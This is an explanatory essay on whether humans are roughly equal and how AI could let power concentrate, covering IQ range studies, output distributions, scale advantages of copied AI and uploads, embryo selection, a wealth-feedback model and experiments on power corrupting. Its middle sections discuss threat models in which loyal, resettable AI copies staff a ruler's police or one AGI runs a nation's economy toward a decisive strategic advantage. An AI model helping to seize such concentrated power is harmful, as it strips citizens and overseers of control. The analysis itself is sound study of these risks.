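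David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose name is on several of the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure the distances themselves. A review by the psychologist William Stephenson describes how he did it in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. Wechsler gathered some ninety sets of measurements, the largest covering nearly 100,000 people. For each ability, he took the second-lowest and second-highest of every 1,000 people and divided the larger figure by the smaller. Some of his ratios were:

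| What Wechsler compared | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a hard substitution task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they think. His ratio for card sorting is fairly persuasive, because the number of cards someone sorts in a minute has a true zero, but his ratio for IQ means very little, because IQ has none. Suppose two people score 55 and 145, a ratio of about 2.6. If the test's designers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the same spread, they would score 955 and 1,045, a ratio of about 1.1.

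Stephenson thought that Wechsler could have found very different ratios if he had looked further. On an intelligence test that University College London gave to its applicants, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. A longer test with more questions would have raised the ratio further, because the quickest applicants would have kept answering while the slowest stayed stuck. The ratio also varies in running, where AI Impacts says the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres but four times as fast over a mile. A researcher can therefore make the human range look wide or narrow by choosing the task.

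The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, objects to Wechsler's use of "capacity" and "ability" as if they were the same. An IQ test measures what a person can do now, not what they could do, just as counting the suitcases in a car boot doesn't show how many it could hold. Some of the measured range may therefore come from schooling or practice that other people could also have.

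### A few people who produce a great deal

People look far less equal when measured by output than by Wechsler's ratios. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. It tested whether their performance better fits a normal curve, on which most people are near the average and extreme cases are very rare, or a power law, which allows many more extreme cases.

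Their largest study counted articles in the leading journals of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. A normal curve would predict that about 35 of the 25,006 authors in agriculture had ten or more articles, but 460 did. The power law fitted better than the normal curve in every field. Grammy nominations followed the same pattern, with 64 people receiving more than ten when the normal curve predicted five.

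Differences in ability don't explain all of this variation. O'Boyle and Aguinis also counted how often politicians won election, and found 173 members of the US House of Representatives who had served more than 13 terms, when a normal curve would predict no more than 13. Safe seats probably explain many of those careers. Beck, Beatty and Sackett argue in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the extreme skew may have come from the measures O'Boyle and Aguinis used.

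Aguinis later revised the conclusion about power laws. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley tested how well seven kinds of curve fit 229 samples, which included bank tellers and grocery checkers as well as film directors. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was a curve whose tail falls much faster than a power law's. In one power law they use as an illustration, the top tenth of people produce 99.5% of the output. On a simple exponential curve, which belongs to the family that fit best, the top tenth produce about a third and everyone else produces the other two thirds.

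Large differences in output can also come from small differences in ability. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires about eight things, such as finding a good problem, knowing how to work on it and persisting until it is finished. If these multiply, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will publish 1.5^8, or about 25, times as many papers. Wechsler similarly thought that genius was only slightly greater than ordinary talent in capacity but vastly greater in what it produced. If so, his small ratios in ability and O'Boyle and Aguinis's long tails in output could both be right.

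### The kind of equality that politics needs

People are not equal in output, but the political argument does not depend on their being equal. Democracies have survived even though some citizens publish 25 times as much as their colleagues and others never finish school. Prolific scientists still depend on farmers and nurses, who can outvote them.

The similarity of human brains is much better established, and it gives some reason to expect people to share motives and be able to learn the same languages. But as Grace's example of broken cars shows, it doesn't guarantee that any two people have similar abilities. People also make deals without examining each other's brains.

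Hibbard's argument holds only if people can understand one another well enough to bargain, to judge whether a proposal would hurt them, and to notice when someone is cheating. The ablest people must also depend on the rest, as Hobbes thought they did. Hibbard came close to this in 2011, when he cited shared languages and shared daily skills as evidence of rough equality.

The evidence supports this kind of equality for most adults, but it comes more from ordinary experience than from psychologists' measurements. Nearly any healthy baby can learn any human language. Juries of more or less randomly chosen people follow expert evidence well enough for courts to rely on them. Many readers of Einstein's popular book on relativity understood the main ideas, though hardly any could have discovered the theory. Understanding an idea usually takes much less ability than coming up with it, so people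 can differ enormously in what they achieve and still argue about the same laws.

People with severe intellectual disabilities often cannot follow a political discussion, and other people usually make important decisions for them. Most adults also need help with a tax code or a complicated contract. But the accountant or lawyer who helps them is another human, whose explanations they can usually follow and whose mistakes another person can find.

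Chatbots have made shared language a less reliable sign of equality than it was in 2011. They use English and French, so they are roughly equal to us by Hibbard's language test, yet each can draw on more law and medicine than any one person could learn. A machine could keep using plain language long after people had lost the ability to check its reasoning or do without its help. A large gap in power could therefore open without the unlearnable languages that Hibbard expected.

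## Whether the advantages of larger and copied minds compound

A mind that is slightly better than its rivals pulls further ahead only if its advantage compounds, meaning that each gain helps produce the next. Hibbard expected this to happen with wealth and intelligence. Machine minds also have scale advantages, because someone can enlarge them, speed them up, copy them and coordinate the copies. Biological brains have hardly any of these advantages.

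### What a mind gains by running on a computer

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveys these gains. He judges a mind by how well it can achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence, so the advantages he lists are advantages in power.

Speed is the simplest advantage. A mind that ran 10% faster than its rivals would have over a month of extra thinking time each year. A trading firm with such a mind could act on news first, and a government could plan its next move while its rival was still working out how to respond to the last one. But speed helps only where thinking is the slow part of the job. A drug company whose chemists thought ten times as fast would still have to wait to see whether patients got better.

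Computers have lately gained power mostly by doing more things side by side, and this doesn't always make a mind faster. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n processors, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n).

When 95% of a job can be split among processors, a thousand of them finish it not quite 20 times as fast as one, and a million do hardly any better. Sotala points out that the extra processors can take on a bigger job instead. With more of them, a tax office might not finish a single audit much sooner, but it could audit everybody. A government that wanted to watch its citizens would benefit in the same way.

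A machine mind could also rewrite parts of itself. Sotala gives an example from production planning, where computers became about 43 million times faster at one standard problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A mind that found improvements like these in its own thinking could use the improved version to look for more, which is the most direct way for intelligence to compound. A company that owned such a mind could also spend the profits from each improvement on finding the next. But production planning is a narrow problem with a clear measure of success. Sotala allows that general intelligence may be a collection of special tricks, which would make it slow to improve. Uploads might find it especially hard to improve themselves, since engineers could copy a brain without understanding it.

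Of these advantages, copying has the most obvious economic value. Sotala quotes a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to the age of 18, and a person can need close to three decades to become ready for some kinds of work. A copy of a trained machine mind needs only a computer to run on. An employer with one excellent engineer could have ten thousand by the end of the day, and a political party could have a canvasser for every street. If the copies can pass skills to one another, only one of them has to learn each skill. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong incentives to make many copies of a capable AI and let them share what they discover.

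Competition might leave each copy poor, as Hanson expects for uploads, but the copies would still control a lot of wealth if they could act together. Large groups of people find this difficult because, as the economist Mancur Olson showed, each member's effort barely affects whether the group succeeds, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Copies that cared only about a shared goal would not be tempted to do this, so they could run a boycott or a lobbying campaign without having to punish shirkers.

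James Bach, one of the writers Sotala discusses, thinks none of this would be new in kind, because companies, churches and governments are already more powerful than any individual and AI would only give them more of the same power. Sotala replies that an organisation can hire more people but cannot make them think faster or copy their skills, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows. Organisations also depend on people who can refuse orders, as Soviet troops did in 1991.

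### Uploads that would give up their lives for the group

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that related uploads could cooperate far more closely than any human group. He calls a group of uploads a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims, much as worker bees do for a hive.

Shulman thinks this might require only quite ordinary opinions, not fanaticism. Some people would regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Only a few people need to think this way, because an upload who does can be copied any number of times.

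A superorganism could save an upload's state when she was most rested and alert. For each short task, it would start a fresh copy from that state, then delete the copy when the task was done to free the computer for the next one. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than about an hour. This gain would not compound, but gains from repeated selection could. A superorganism could train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the most successful as the starting point for the next round, and delete the others. Uploads who objected to being deleted could not compete with this, and in a market where wages barely paid for hardware, even a modest disadvantage could ruin them.

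A ruler could use the same method. He could test one upload's loyalty exhaustively, then staff the army, the police and the civil service with copies of her, replacing each copy with a fresh one before experience changed her mind. Shulman suggests there might be one such official for every other resident. He notes that these officials could enforce a liberal constitution as well as a tyranny. Rival governments might also use copies from both sides as joint inspectors, and reset them regularly so that they could not take away the other side's secrets.

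In war, a superorganism could take risks that would be unthinkable for anyone else. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For people who care about their own survival, striking first would mean a 90% chance of dying. A superorganism would find the same losses routine because it deletes and replaces its members every day, and it could rebuild its computers with what it captured.

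Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* replies that shared values are difficult to achieve and that their benefits are easy to exaggerate. Evolution has produced close loyalty within families and teams but much less within species or nations. Even perfect agreement about goals does not guarantee good coordination. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts would provide most of the gains. For example, an upload could agree, before anyone copied her, that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expects groups of copies to be somewhat larger than today's firms but far smaller than a civilisation.

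His best objection is that copies change as they learn. A copy that spends ten years practising maritime law becomes a better maritime lawyer but also a different person, and nobody may know how to merge her with a sister copy who spent those years designing bridges. If a superorganism lets its members keep what they learn, their loyalty becomes less certain. It can keep them loyal by repeatedly resetting them to the same saved state, but then it loses most of what they learned.

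This seriously limits how well a superorganism could run an economy. It limits how well one could control a population less, because guarding a building or reading other people's messages doesn't take ten years to learn. A ruler could use resettable copies as police and let the lawyers and engineers develop as individuals. Copying may therefore help a ruler hold on to power even if it does much less for productivity.

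### Why firms stop growing

Large firms have many advantages over small ones. They can spread the cost of a factory or a design over more customers, and some products, such as telephone networks, are worth more when more people use them. Yet firms usually stop growing long before they take over the economy, partly because coordination gets harder. Ten people can form 45 pairs that might need to talk or might quarrel, while a hundred people can form 4,950. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but someone has to check whether the managers are telling the truth.

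In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that AI would remove much of this cost. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as a person. If every worker in a company were a copy of one AGI that wanted whatever the chief executive wanted, nobody would hide bad news, pad a budget or expand a department for personal gain, so the company could keep growing.

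Dai also thinks such companies would gain by merging across industries. Suppose one company has a monopoly on engines and another has a monopoly on trucks. The engine maker charges well above its costs, and the truck maker adds its own mark-up. Trucks become so expensive that the two companies would earn more in total by selling more of them at a lower price. If they merged, the engine division could supply engines at cost. When human companies merge, office politics often wipe out such gains, but Dai expects AGI companies to avoid most of that. On efficiency grounds alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run everything. He suggests that some countries will notice this, nationalise all their industries and put them under a single AGI that serves a supreme leader or a small group.

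Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised several doubts in comments on Dai's post. In large companies, he had struggled more with understanding a big, complicated plan than with disagreeing with the company's aims. Copies of an AGI might therefore share every value and still lack the information they needed. Dai answered that the company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses, with a chief executive who looked for occasional gains from coordinating them. Shah replied that the company would have no replacement for a division that had a monopoly and did badly. But he came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the larger cost.

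Dai is right about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain. He points out that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and that their mistake should make people cautious about theories like his. Soviet planners had many problems besides disloyal subordinates, including not knowing what millions of households wanted and having no competitors whose success would reveal their mistakes. A single AGI would collect information far better, but it would still lack outside competitors. Its copies would also share its blind spots, so one flaw could disable every factory at once.

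Uploads should gain less than AGIs from Dai's effect. Dai argues that a group of uploads must either give each task to the person best at it, which brings in people with different values, or use copies of one person, who cannot be the best at everything. An AGI might be able to specialise without changing its values.

Shah thought the danger lay with governments rather than companies, since laws already stop firms from merging into giants. Dai replied that governments have those laws partly because monopolies are inefficient, and that if giant firms became efficient, a country that kept the laws would grow more slowly than its rivals. Shah was not convinced that this would matter much, because a country does not disappear when its economy grows slowly. He accepted, though, that military rivalry would create real pressure to centralise.

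Economies of scale do not by themselves give one country power over the others. If every large country had similar AI, each could put its economy under one system and none would overtake the rest. Citizens could then lose power to their own governments while power remained divided among countries. To get ahead, a country would have to start with better AI or keep its discoveries secret. As Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence*, an AI with perfectly loyal parts would be good at secrecy because it would have no unhappy employees for competitors to bribe.

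### How slowly biological minds improve

Nobody can copy a living person or run her brain twice as fast. Embryo selection, the most developed method of raising intelligence, can only affect people not yet born.

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and predict a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to use. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much this could raise intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses those estimates, reports an average gain of about 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos.

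Shulman and Bostrom got that figure by assuming that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 11.5 points. The best of a hundred would be about 19 points above average, and the best of a thousand about 24. Going from ten embryos to a thousand would therefore only about double the gain. Most IVF patients have closer to five embryos than ten.

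Prediction is also far from perfect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, estimated that selecting from ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points using common genetic variants, and about 3 with the best predictor of 2016. After allowing for eggs that fail to develop and pregnancies that fail, the realistic gain was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Predictors have improved since then. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reported a simulated gain of 6 points from ten embryos, but noted that a person's score typically changes by 8 points on a retest a month later. Parents could therefore easily fail to notice any difference in a particular child. This variation matters less for the effect on a large group, where random changes in test scores would mostly cancel out.

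By 2026 parents could pay to have embryos screened for traits such as IQ. Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from the IQ predictor sold by one American company, Herasight, at 6 to 9 points. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), screening costs up to $50,000, and IVF adds thousands more. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, said current evidence does not support the scores' accuracy or safety, particularly for complicated traits such as IQ. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France ban this kind of selection, though with loopholes.

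Even the higher estimates are small by historical standards. *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, says that average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. A gain of 6 to 9 points equals two or three decades of that rise, although it would go to the children of people who can afford $50,000 rather than to whole populations, as the earlier gains did.

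The gains also arrive slowly. A child whose parents chose her as an embryo in 2026 will start work in the late 2040s. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger effects over several generations. How much one family gains depends on whom its members marry. Suppose each round of selection adds 6 points. A selected child who has children with an unselected partner passes on half of her gain on average, so the next generation is 3 + 6 = 9 points ahead. If the pattern continues, the generation after that is 10.5 points ahead, and the family never gets more than 12 points ahead. If selected families married only one another, they could be 24 points ahead after four generations, or roughly a century.

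Iterated embryo selection could be much more powerful. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process many times before anyone was born. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, which for IQ would mean 45 points or more. But scientists cannot yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and the page gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth by that method. The AI safety organisation MIRI suggested in *New Paper* (2013) that iterated selection might be the only enhancement besides uploading strong enough to change how well people handle the arrival of advanced AI. It would have to arrive soon, since the children would need time to grow up.

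Brain implants would avoid the wait because adults could have them. Bostrom doubted that they would lead to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, he thought that surgery was risky, that implants would struggle to get information into the brain better than eyes and ears already do, and that the brain would probably be the bottleneck anyway. He also thought people could not download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Today's implants mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury, for example by reducing the tremor of Parkinson's disease or letting a paralysed person move a cursor. A healthy person who wants to be cleverer in 2026 will get more help from a chatbot than from an implant.

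None of these methods would let a rich man keep buying himself a larger brain, as Hibbard imagines. Embryo selection would make his children more intelligent, but they might disagree with him. For the next few decades, the loop between wealth and intelligence will therefore have to run mainly through machines that rich people own.

### A model of wealth that feeds on itself

Hibbard wrote that the feedback between wealth and intelligence "will create a divergence of intelligence levels". Feedback alone is not enough to do that, as a very simple model can illustrate. Let W be a person's wealth and let it grow according to

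dW/dt = kW^g.

The left side is how fast wealth is growing at a given moment. The constant k sets the general pace, and g describes how strongly growth depends on the wealth a person already has. When g is above zero, there is positive feedback, because a larger fortune adds more wealth per year than a smaller one. Intelligence has no separate term because g represents the strength of the whole assumed loop, in which money buys intelligence and intelligence helps to earn more money.

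Take k = 0.1 and two people with starting fortunes of 1 and 10. The equation then gives these results:

| g | Time | Smaller fortune | Larger fortune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 36 | 66.6 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 100 | 22,026 | 220,265 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1.78 | 228 | 128 |

The results differ because percentage growth equals kW^(g − 1). When g is 1, both fortunes grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays constant. When g is 0.5, the smaller fortune initially grows at 10% per unit of time and the larger at only about 3%, so the poorer person catches up in relative terms, although the absolute gap still widens from 9 to about 31. When g is 1.5, the larger fortune initially grows at about 32%, and its lead keeps increasing.

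The fortunes therefore diverge only if growth is more than proportional to wealth. In the last case, the larger fortune would become infinite shortly after t = 6.3. This is impossible, so a real fortune can grow this way only until its owner runs short of something that money cannot quickly buy.

A value of g slightly above 1 is enough to widen the gap greatly if it lasts. At g = 1.1, the ratio between the two fortunes rises from 10 to about 200 by t = 50. At g = 0.9, it falls to about 5 over the same period. Nobody can measure the strength of the loop accurately enough to tell these cases apart in advance, so confident predictions are hard to justify.

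It may also be easier for g to exceed 1 than it seems. Someone who puts her money in an index fund already has a g of about 1, since ten times the money earns ten times the income. If a larger fortune also buys better advice that raises her percentage return even slightly, g goes above 1. Spending, taxes and division among heirs can bring it back down.

### What the evidence suggests about growth

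Past evidence mostly points to values near 1. Large American university endowments have tended to earn higher returns than small ones, partly because they can afford better managers, but very large investment funds often struggle to beat the market because their own trades move prices against them. Among established companies, percentage growth depends only weakly on size, a pattern known as Gibrat's law. However, all of this evidence comes from a time when money could not buy a much better mind.

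The returns to computing power seem to diminish. Language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to train them, but each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each improvement requires ten times the budget of the one before, g exceeds 1 only if each also earns its owner more than ten times as much.

Some kinds of work might bring more than proportional returns. A slightly better translation program is worth slightly more to most customers, but a slightly better trading program can take nearly all the profit from a trade, and a slightly better legal team can win the whole case, because even a small lead can decide a contest. Lobbying, election campaigns and war are contests too, so growth could be more than proportional in the activities that bring power while it stays modest in the rest of the economy.

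Running twice as many copies of a mind, as opposed to building a better one, can get about twice as much work done until the useful work runs out, which again suggests a g of about 1. Fixed costs give larger firms a further advantage for a while, because each copy bears a smaller share of them. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and each copy costs $1,000 a year to run. Over one year, a firm pays $101,000 per copy if it runs 10,000 copies, $1,100 if it runs ten million, and $1,010 if it runs a hundred million. Fixed costs can keep small firms out of the market, but they give the largest firm very little advantage over the second largest.

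The economy as a whole might well grow more than in proportion to its workers and machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about how fast AI could make economies grow, explains why. Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output, and the extra workers would also have new ideas that raised everyone's productivity, so output would more than double. Economies cannot grow this way today because investors can buy more machines but not more people. If AI can replace workers, investors can buy more labor too. The review also considers what might prevent this, including tasks that are hard to automate, regulation, and customers who prefer things made by people.

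Explosive growth in the whole economy would not necessarily make one fortune pull away from the others. Suppose ideas spread freely, so that everyone's percentage growth depends on total wealth T instead of their own:

dW/dt = kT^h × W, with h greater than zero.

Growth then speeds up equally for everyone as the world gets richer, so a person who starts with a tenth of her neighbour's wealth still has a tenth as much at the end. Their fortunes diverge only if owners can keep the benefits of their discoveries to themselves. Cheap AI and open models make that harder, while the loyal and secretive workforces that Bostrom and Dai describe would make it easier.

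Coordination costs are the hardest part to judge, because our main evidence comes from human organisations and machine minds would differ from them in the ways that matter here. If Dai is right that conflicts of interest account for most of the cost, an AI-run firm could stay above 1 at sizes where a human firm would have stalled. If Shah's early worry about huge and complicated plans is closer to right, the AI-run firm would also stall, but later. Even a short period above 1 could matter a lot if the leader used it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete domination of the world.

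## Whether power corrupts the people who hold it

How dangerous such a lead would be depends partly on how power changes the person who gets it. Hibbard's 2011 argument relied on the maxim that power corrupts. The English historian Lord Acton wrote this in a private letter about medieval popes, sent in April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and fellow historian. According to the introduction to Acton's *Letter to Archbishop Mandell Creighton*, Creighton thought modern writers were too critical of people in authority.

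Acton replied in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* that if historians presume anything about rulers, they should presume against them, and more strongly the more power a ruler had. His reason was that the law could not reach such people in their lifetimes. "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," he wrote. He then made a separate claim, that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence but no authority, and he thought authority made them worse.

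Acton's examples include Elizabeth I, said to have asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III, said to have ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. They show that rulers commit great crimes, but not that the same people would have been better as private citizens. The historian Herbert Butterfield later remarked, in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, that Acton's maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. A ruler is less to blame if the throne would have corrupted anybody. That is a fair point about blame, but it gives anyone deciding whether to give a person power more reason for caution.

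At least four explanations fit Acton's examples. Power may change people for the worse. It may only reveal what they were like all along, because they can at last do as they please. People who are already corrupt, or easily corrupted, may be the ones who seek power and win it. Or a ruler may be unable to keep power without doing terrible things. All four could be true together, but they lead to different predictions about a person who received great power by lottery:

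| Explanation | How a person picked at random would behave | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | Decently at first, then worse | Short terms of office |
| Power reveals people | As they always wanted to | Testing people's character beforehand |
| The wrong people get power | About as well as anyone else | Changing how people get power |
| Keeping power takes bad acts | Badly, or they would lose it | Making it safe to leave office |

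### How a sincere revolutionary could become a tyrant

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested an evolutionary reason why power might change people. If a chief among our ancestors could take many wives and give his own children more of the meat, men who used power this way would have left more descendants. But a tribe would not choose a chief who said he wanted more wives, and people are not perfect liars. A man who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt, and that the tribe needed him as its new chief, would have been far more convincing.

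Evolution could therefore have favoured men who sincerely want justice while they are out of power, but who enjoy power once they have it and feel they deserve some reward. The young revolutionary doesn't know how he will feel once he has power, and he has no secret plan to abuse it. Yudkowsky guesses that most of the original Communist revolutionaries really wanted to help the workers.

He describes writing an account of his experience with a reporter who had written an unfair article about him. He realised that he could make the reporter look bad and that nobody would challenge him, and he felt a rush of pleasure that he had to fight down. He concluded that people whom power corrupts are not a different kind of person from the rest of us. He also thinks the temptation can be beaten, as George Washington showed when he refused a crown.

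Yudkowsky concedes that hunter-gatherer bands are a problem for this account. Their men are fairly equal and act together to stop anyone from rising far above the others, so there may have been few chiefs to overthrow and little to gain by overthrowing them. But the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that such bands mock, shun and occasionally kill men who try to dominate, which suggests that the desire to dominate exists even there. A man who openly abused his position would have risked his life, so evolution probably favored more cautious behavior, such as treating others well when they could punish him and taking advantage of them when they couldn't. If so, a ruler whom nobody can punish would be especially worrying.

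Readers raised other objections. Hitler and Stalin used their power to gain more of it and to destroy enemies, much more than for luxury or children, which is not what one would expect from a drive to leave descendants. Some revolutionaries approved of mass killing before they had any power, so gaining it need not have changed them. People also differ in how generous they are, partly for genetic reasons, so elections, boardrooms and one-party states may each put a different sort of person in power.

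One reader proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on a particular theory of human nature. On this view, morality is a way for people of roughly equal power to settle their conflicts. Someone much more powerful has less need to compromise, because he can push the others aside. This reverses Hobbes's reasoning about near-equality. The explanation would apply to uploads and AI systems as well as to people, unless they cared about those they did not need. It also means that a ruler who had behaved well out of prudence could start behaving badly without any change in his character.

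### What happens when psychologists hand out power

In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed an influential theory of how power changes people. They argued that powerful people have more to gain and less to fear, so they think quickly and automatically, act on impulse and feel cheerful, a state that psychologists call "approach". People with little power face more threats and punishments, so they think more carefully and hold back. In Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017), Keltner compares powerful people's loss of inhibition to that of some patients with damage to the brain's frontal lobes.

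On this theory, powerful people do more of whatever they feel like doing. They need not become cruel, and a generous person might give more away. The theory is rather hard to refute because it is compatible both with power changing people and with power revealing what they were already like.

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, tested one prediction of the idea that power corrupts. First, 118 students filled in a questionnaire about how much influence they usually had over other people. Then, in pairs of strangers, they took turns describing something that had caused them great pain. Among listeners who felt they had little power, distress rose by 0.36 and compassion by 0.31 for each standard deviation increase in the speaker's distress. Among listeners who felt powerful, neither rose.

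The powerful listeners judged how upset the speaker was about as accurately as the others did, but they were less interested in getting to know the speaker. This is more troubling than a failure to notice, because better information would not have helped. But the differences were modest (standardised effects of 0.20 for distress and 0.25 for compassion), and the one for distress only just reached statistical significance. The study also did not give anyone power, so the explanation may instead be that people who care little about strangers find it easier to get their own way.

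To separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it, researchers have to assign power at random. CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) describes two experiments that did this with about 300 students. Jason Gwinn, who led the study, said the aim was to learn about power itself. Students in the more powerful roles credited their less powerful classmates with fewer of the traits that set humans apart from animals.

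David Kipnis ran the classic experiment on whether power corrupts in 1972. He asked 28 business students to supervise workers who, unknown to the students, did not exist. Half of the supervisors could give raises, cut pay or transfer people, while the others could only try to persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence someone. By itself this is not corruption, because a manager who can offer a raise may reasonably offer one.

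The supervisors' opinions of their workers are more revealing. Those with powers rated the workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that person. They tended to attribute the work to pay, whereas supervisors without powers were nearly three times as likely to credit the worker's own motivation. Only 35% of those with powers wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, against 79% of the others. If half of the students were in each group, that is 5 people against 11, so the exact figures mean little. But the mechanism is plausible, because someone who gets everything done through rewards and threats may never find out who would have helped without them.

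MacLellan tried to repeat Kipnis's experiment and found almost no use of power. But he had only seven participants, too few to settle the question, and he counted only threats. Every supervisor who could offer a raise did so, which Kipnis would presumably have counted as using power, so the two results are closer than they look.

### Paying leaders to be selfish

A better test gives people real power over real money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. Each leader decided how much he and his followers would be paid. Some leaders had more power because they had three followers instead of one, a fourth and greedier option to choose from, or both. The researchers counted a choice as corrupt if it enriched the leader and cost the followers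 more than he gained. The probability of a corrupt choice was 39% for leaders with neither kind of extra power, about 60% for those with one kind, and 78% for those with both.

Their other experiment used 168 leaders and lasted for fifteen rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Randomly chosen leaders then got two more followers after the fifth round and the greedier option after the tenth. The payments, in points worth two cents each, were as follows:

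| Leader's position | Default | Selfish choice | Greediest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower | Leader 100, follower 70 | Leader 150, follower 10 | Not available |
| Three followers | Leader 100, followers 70 each | Leader 150, followers 50 each | Not available |
| Three followers and an extra option | Leader 100, followers 70 each | Leader 150, followers 50 each | Leader 250, followers 10 each |

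Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Among those who said this, 47% of the leaders who stayed at low power never chose selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

Selection for power cannot explain this result, because chance decided who got more power. It is less clear that power changed anyone's conscience. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

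benefit = L + lx − θ × max(x − n, 0).

In this model, L is the leader's starting pay, x is the number of steps he takes in his own favour, l is what he earns from each step, and n is the furthest step the group would accept. Guilt lowers his payoff by θ for each step past n, so he goes past n only if l is greater than θ. This guilt per step is assumed to fall as his power rises, which would be corruption in Acton's sense.

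But the payments changed along with the power. With three followers, the selfish choice took 20 points from each follower instead of 60. The extra option tripled what a leader could gain, from $1 a round to $3. A leader who felt $2 worth of guilt for breaking the rule at all would turn down $1 and accept $3, even if his conscience hadn't weakened. The timing fits this explanation fairly well. The estimated probability that a leader who gained power would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at the start, 25% with more followers and 39% once the greedier option appeared, and only the last increase was clearly larger than chance would explain.

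Rulers may abuse power because their consciences have weakened or because they have more to gain. The cause makes little difference to the people they harm, but it matters for prevention. Limiting what a leader can take would reduce temptation even if nothing can be done about character.

### Whether good people stay good

In the Swiss experiment, leaders' honesty scores on a personality test predicted how selfish they were at the start, but honesty did not protect them as their power grew. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2012. They studied 173 working adults and 102 students, measuring their "moral identity", or how central being fair and caring was to their idea of themselves. Among the workers, those with more power reported more cheating of their employers, but only if their moral identity was weak.

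The students wrote about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved their chance of winning a $100 prize but risked emptying the pool for everyone. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. If this is right, power made people with a strong moral identity less selfish, as one would expect if power reveals character.

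An older experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, which MacLellan also describes, had a similar result. Students divided work between themselves and someone absent. Those who generally thought of relationships as exchanges used their power to give the other person more work, while those who felt responsible for others took more of it themselves.

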